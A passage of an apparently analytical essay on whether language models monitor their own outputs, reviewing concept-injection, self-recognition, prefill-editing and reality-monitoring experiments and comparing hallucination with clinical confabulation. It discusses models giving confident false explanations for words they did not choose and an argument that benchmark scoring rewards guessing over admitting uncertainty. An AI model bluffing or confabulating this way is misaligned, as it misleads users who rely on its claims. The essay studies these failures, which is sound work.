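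A second experiment bears more directly on monitoring, because the model has to assess a reply that appears to be its own. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident.

It could have reached this verdict by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" made no sense. So Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activations while it was processing the original sentence, before the inserted reply. The visible conversation didn't change, but the model now tended to accept the word as its own. He tried 50 pairs of sentences and words and added several controls:

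- Injecting the concept of some other word tested whether any disturbance would do.
- Injecting the right concept only after the inserted reply had no similar effect.
- Asking the model to copy out the sentence tested whether the injection had stopped it from reading the text.

The effect appeared only in a range of layers centred slightly over halfway through the network. It was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models. Detecting injected thoughts worked best in a layer about two-thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

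After accepting the word, the model also explained why it had thought of it. Sometimes it confidently gave a plausible reason, but in the bread example it gave a strange one and then withdrew it. We know these reasons are false because Lindsey supplied the word. People in the choice-blindness experiment also explained choices they had not made, but they missed most of the swaps without anyone altering their brains, whereas the model usually detected the insertion unless someone altered its states.

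G. and Lindsey followed this up in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then forced its answer to begin "Haggis is". They then asked it whether someone else had written that beginning. When they replaced the cached keys and values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, making haggis the expected topic, the model no longer reported the insertion.

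When they tried this with five subjects, the model's probability of reporting an insertion fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the other. The reverse swap made the model deny that answers it had freely written were its own. This happened in all eight subjects they tried, although they tested the swap at several moments and counted a subject as a success if any of them worked. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, when it could affect only the later passes that produced the verdict, so the model must have been using the cached states to judge its answer. This is evidence that the model has causal access to whether an answer fits an earlier plan, but not evidence that it has access to why it chose the answer.

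Some models also seem to recognise their own text without being asked to. Five chat models from different developers each predicted the next word with more confidence when reading their own answers than when reading another model's. The smallest models and a base model didn't show this effect, which appeared with later training. It depended partly on how surprising each word was to the model. But changing only the part of the model's states that represents surprise and uncertainty didn't affect its judgment of whether someone had inserted text. A model may therefore have several narrow monitors, much as Hirstein suggests people do.

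### How much do these results show?

A monitor has to correct errors as well as detect them, and a model that notices a change doesn't always correct it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) edited reasoning that models had written earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 told edited from unedited reasoning with 67.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and it resisted the edited reasoning in 48.6 per cent of cases. With stronger prompting, it detected 95 per cent of the edits. Across models, those better at detecting edits were hardly any better at resisting them (correlation 0.08).

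*Can LLMs Introspect?* questions what models detect in the injection experiments. The researchers added a condition in which they changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B detected injections with few false alarms, but they also often reported an injection after the strange prompt. When the researchers also offered "the text was manipulated" as an answer, the models failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

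*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also objects that models can tell that something is wrong without being able to identify the injected concept. But Claude had to name the concept to succeed, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model's answers carried information about which of nine concepts they had used, though only about 1 bit under the most favourable prompt, of the roughly 3.2 needed for a perfect answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) sensibly grades detecting an injection and naming the concept separately.

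An alarm that responds to anything unusual would count as a monitor if it could stop a false claim. But an invented article isn't unusual to the model, which produced the title, authors and journal because they were likely. The alarm would probably stay silent, and a check on authorship would correctly identify the words as the model's own.

The inserted-word experiment also avoids much of the criticism. *Can LLMs Introspect?* didn't repeat it, and injecting the concept in the original experiment made the model less likely to say that something was wrong, whereas a general alarm would make it more likely to. The experiment is therefore the clearest case of a check that researchers can cause to fail. But the check covers only whether the model meant to say a word, so it can miss a false statement that the model meant to make.

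### Can a model remember who said what?

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) gave models a memory test from psychology. Reality monitoring is judging whether a memory came from the outside world or from one's own imagination. The researchers gave the model either a pair of words to repeat or one word to pair with a word of its own. Later, they asked the model whether the second word had come from the user or from itself.

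The study tested six chat models. Four were versions of Gemma 3, two with 12 billion weights and two with 27 billion, with the two versions at each size compressed differently. The other two were Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 16×17B. When the question came directly after the pair, every model identified its own words correctly every time, but this was an easy task because the model had only just produced the word. Accuracy on words from the user varied, partly because some models copied the word incorrectly.

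In another experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before the questions began.

| After the delay | Own words identified correctly | User's words identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.46% | 76.34% |
| With feedback on each answer | 56.68% | 56.50% |
| Average | 47.57% | 66.42% |

A model that tended to answer "the user" whenever it was unsure would also score higher on the user's words, so the higher score doesn't show that models remember those words better. Without feedback, most of the models could barely tell the two sources apart, though Llama 3.3 70B clearly could. Feedback made Gemma 3 12B worse than chance, as if it had swapped the two answers. Across the models, confidence no longer depended on whether an answer was right.

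People who take similar tests also tend to attribute imagined words to someone else. But the models' mistakes need a different explanation from a patient's lost memory, because the conversation recorded the source of each word. If the whole conversation was still in the input, the models failed to use a record they had. The researchers left the maximum input length at the software's default, so the software may have dropped some earlier pairs in a long session.

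The result makes it doubtful that these models reliably track their own contributions over a long conversation. A chatbot that loses track could later treat its imaginary article as something the user provided. The result is weaker evidence about spontaneous confabulation, since Schnider found that poor source memory didn't predict which patients would act on their confabulations. The models are also much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1, and we can't infer from a word-pair task how newer models would do.

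### Broken, missing and overruled monitors

The chatbot might have invented its article because its monitor is broken, because it never learned to check this kind of claim, or because its training taught it to answer in spite of a check. The output would be the same in each case, but the explanations have different consequences for the comparison with clinical confabulation.

The comparison with clinical confabulation fits best when the monitor is broken. Ferrando and colleagues broke one by stopping Gemma from using its unknown-name feature, and the model then declined questions about unknown names much less often than before. This is close to Hirstein's account of patients. Ordinary chatbots have not been damaged in this way, though. When a familiar name leads a model to invent a paper, the monitor may be intact but mistaken, since familiarity is an imperfect guide to knowledge.

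That isn't the same kind of failure under a clinical theory that requires damage. But it resembles the failure Triviño and colleagues proposed, in which the monitor is intact but isn't triggered, because the known-name features wrongly suppress the model's tendency to decline.

If a model never learned a monitor, the comparison with a failed monitor doesn't hold. A base model that continues a sentence about Wilson Brown with a made-up birthplace is doing what its training rewarded, and no check has failed. Some checks appear only with later training. Lindsey found that base models were no more likely to report an injected concept when one was present than when none was, and G. and Lindsey found that models learned to recognize their own text during chat training. A chat model could likewise have learned to decline questions about unknown people but not requests for studies that don't exist.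 An invented study may still be confabulation under an epistemic definition.

A monitor is *overruled* if it registers a problem but training has taught the model to answer anyway. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and his colleagues gave a reason to expect this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025). Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore favour models that guess.

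If a wrong answer carries a penalty of c points and the chance of being right is p, guessing scores p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 points, it needs more than a 75 per cent chance.

This argument explains why a model might guess, but it doesn't show that the model has a doubt to overrule. The same rewards could prevent it from learning a useful check. Lindsey's comparison of different versions of Claude doesn't settle this either. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often claimed to notice injected thoughts when there were none, while the ordinary versions almost never did. Later training evidently affects how readily a model makes an unfounded claim, but we can't tell from these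 false alarms whether an internal signal contradicted them.

Even if a model's monitor were proven to be overruled, the comparison with confabulating patients would hold only in part. A student who guesses in an exam because blanks earn nothing has a working monitor and a reason to ignore it. If she writes her guess as though she were certain, she is bluffing, whereas a confabulating patient has no doubt to hide. A model whose doubt still influenced its answer, for instance by leading it to choose details that are hard to check, would be closer to the student. If training had instead cut the doubt off from everything that shapes the answer, the model would be closer to the patient, because no sign of a problem would reach the part that answers.

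Researchers could begin to separate these possibilities by telling the model that it will lose points for wrong answers. If it then stops inventing articles but still names real ones, it had usable information about the difference that it had not been using. If it withholds real and invented articles equally often, it has only become more cautious. Researchers could then look for the signal behind the change and strengthen it under the original instructions. If that alone makes the model withhold the invented article, they will have found a monitor whose signal had been overridden.
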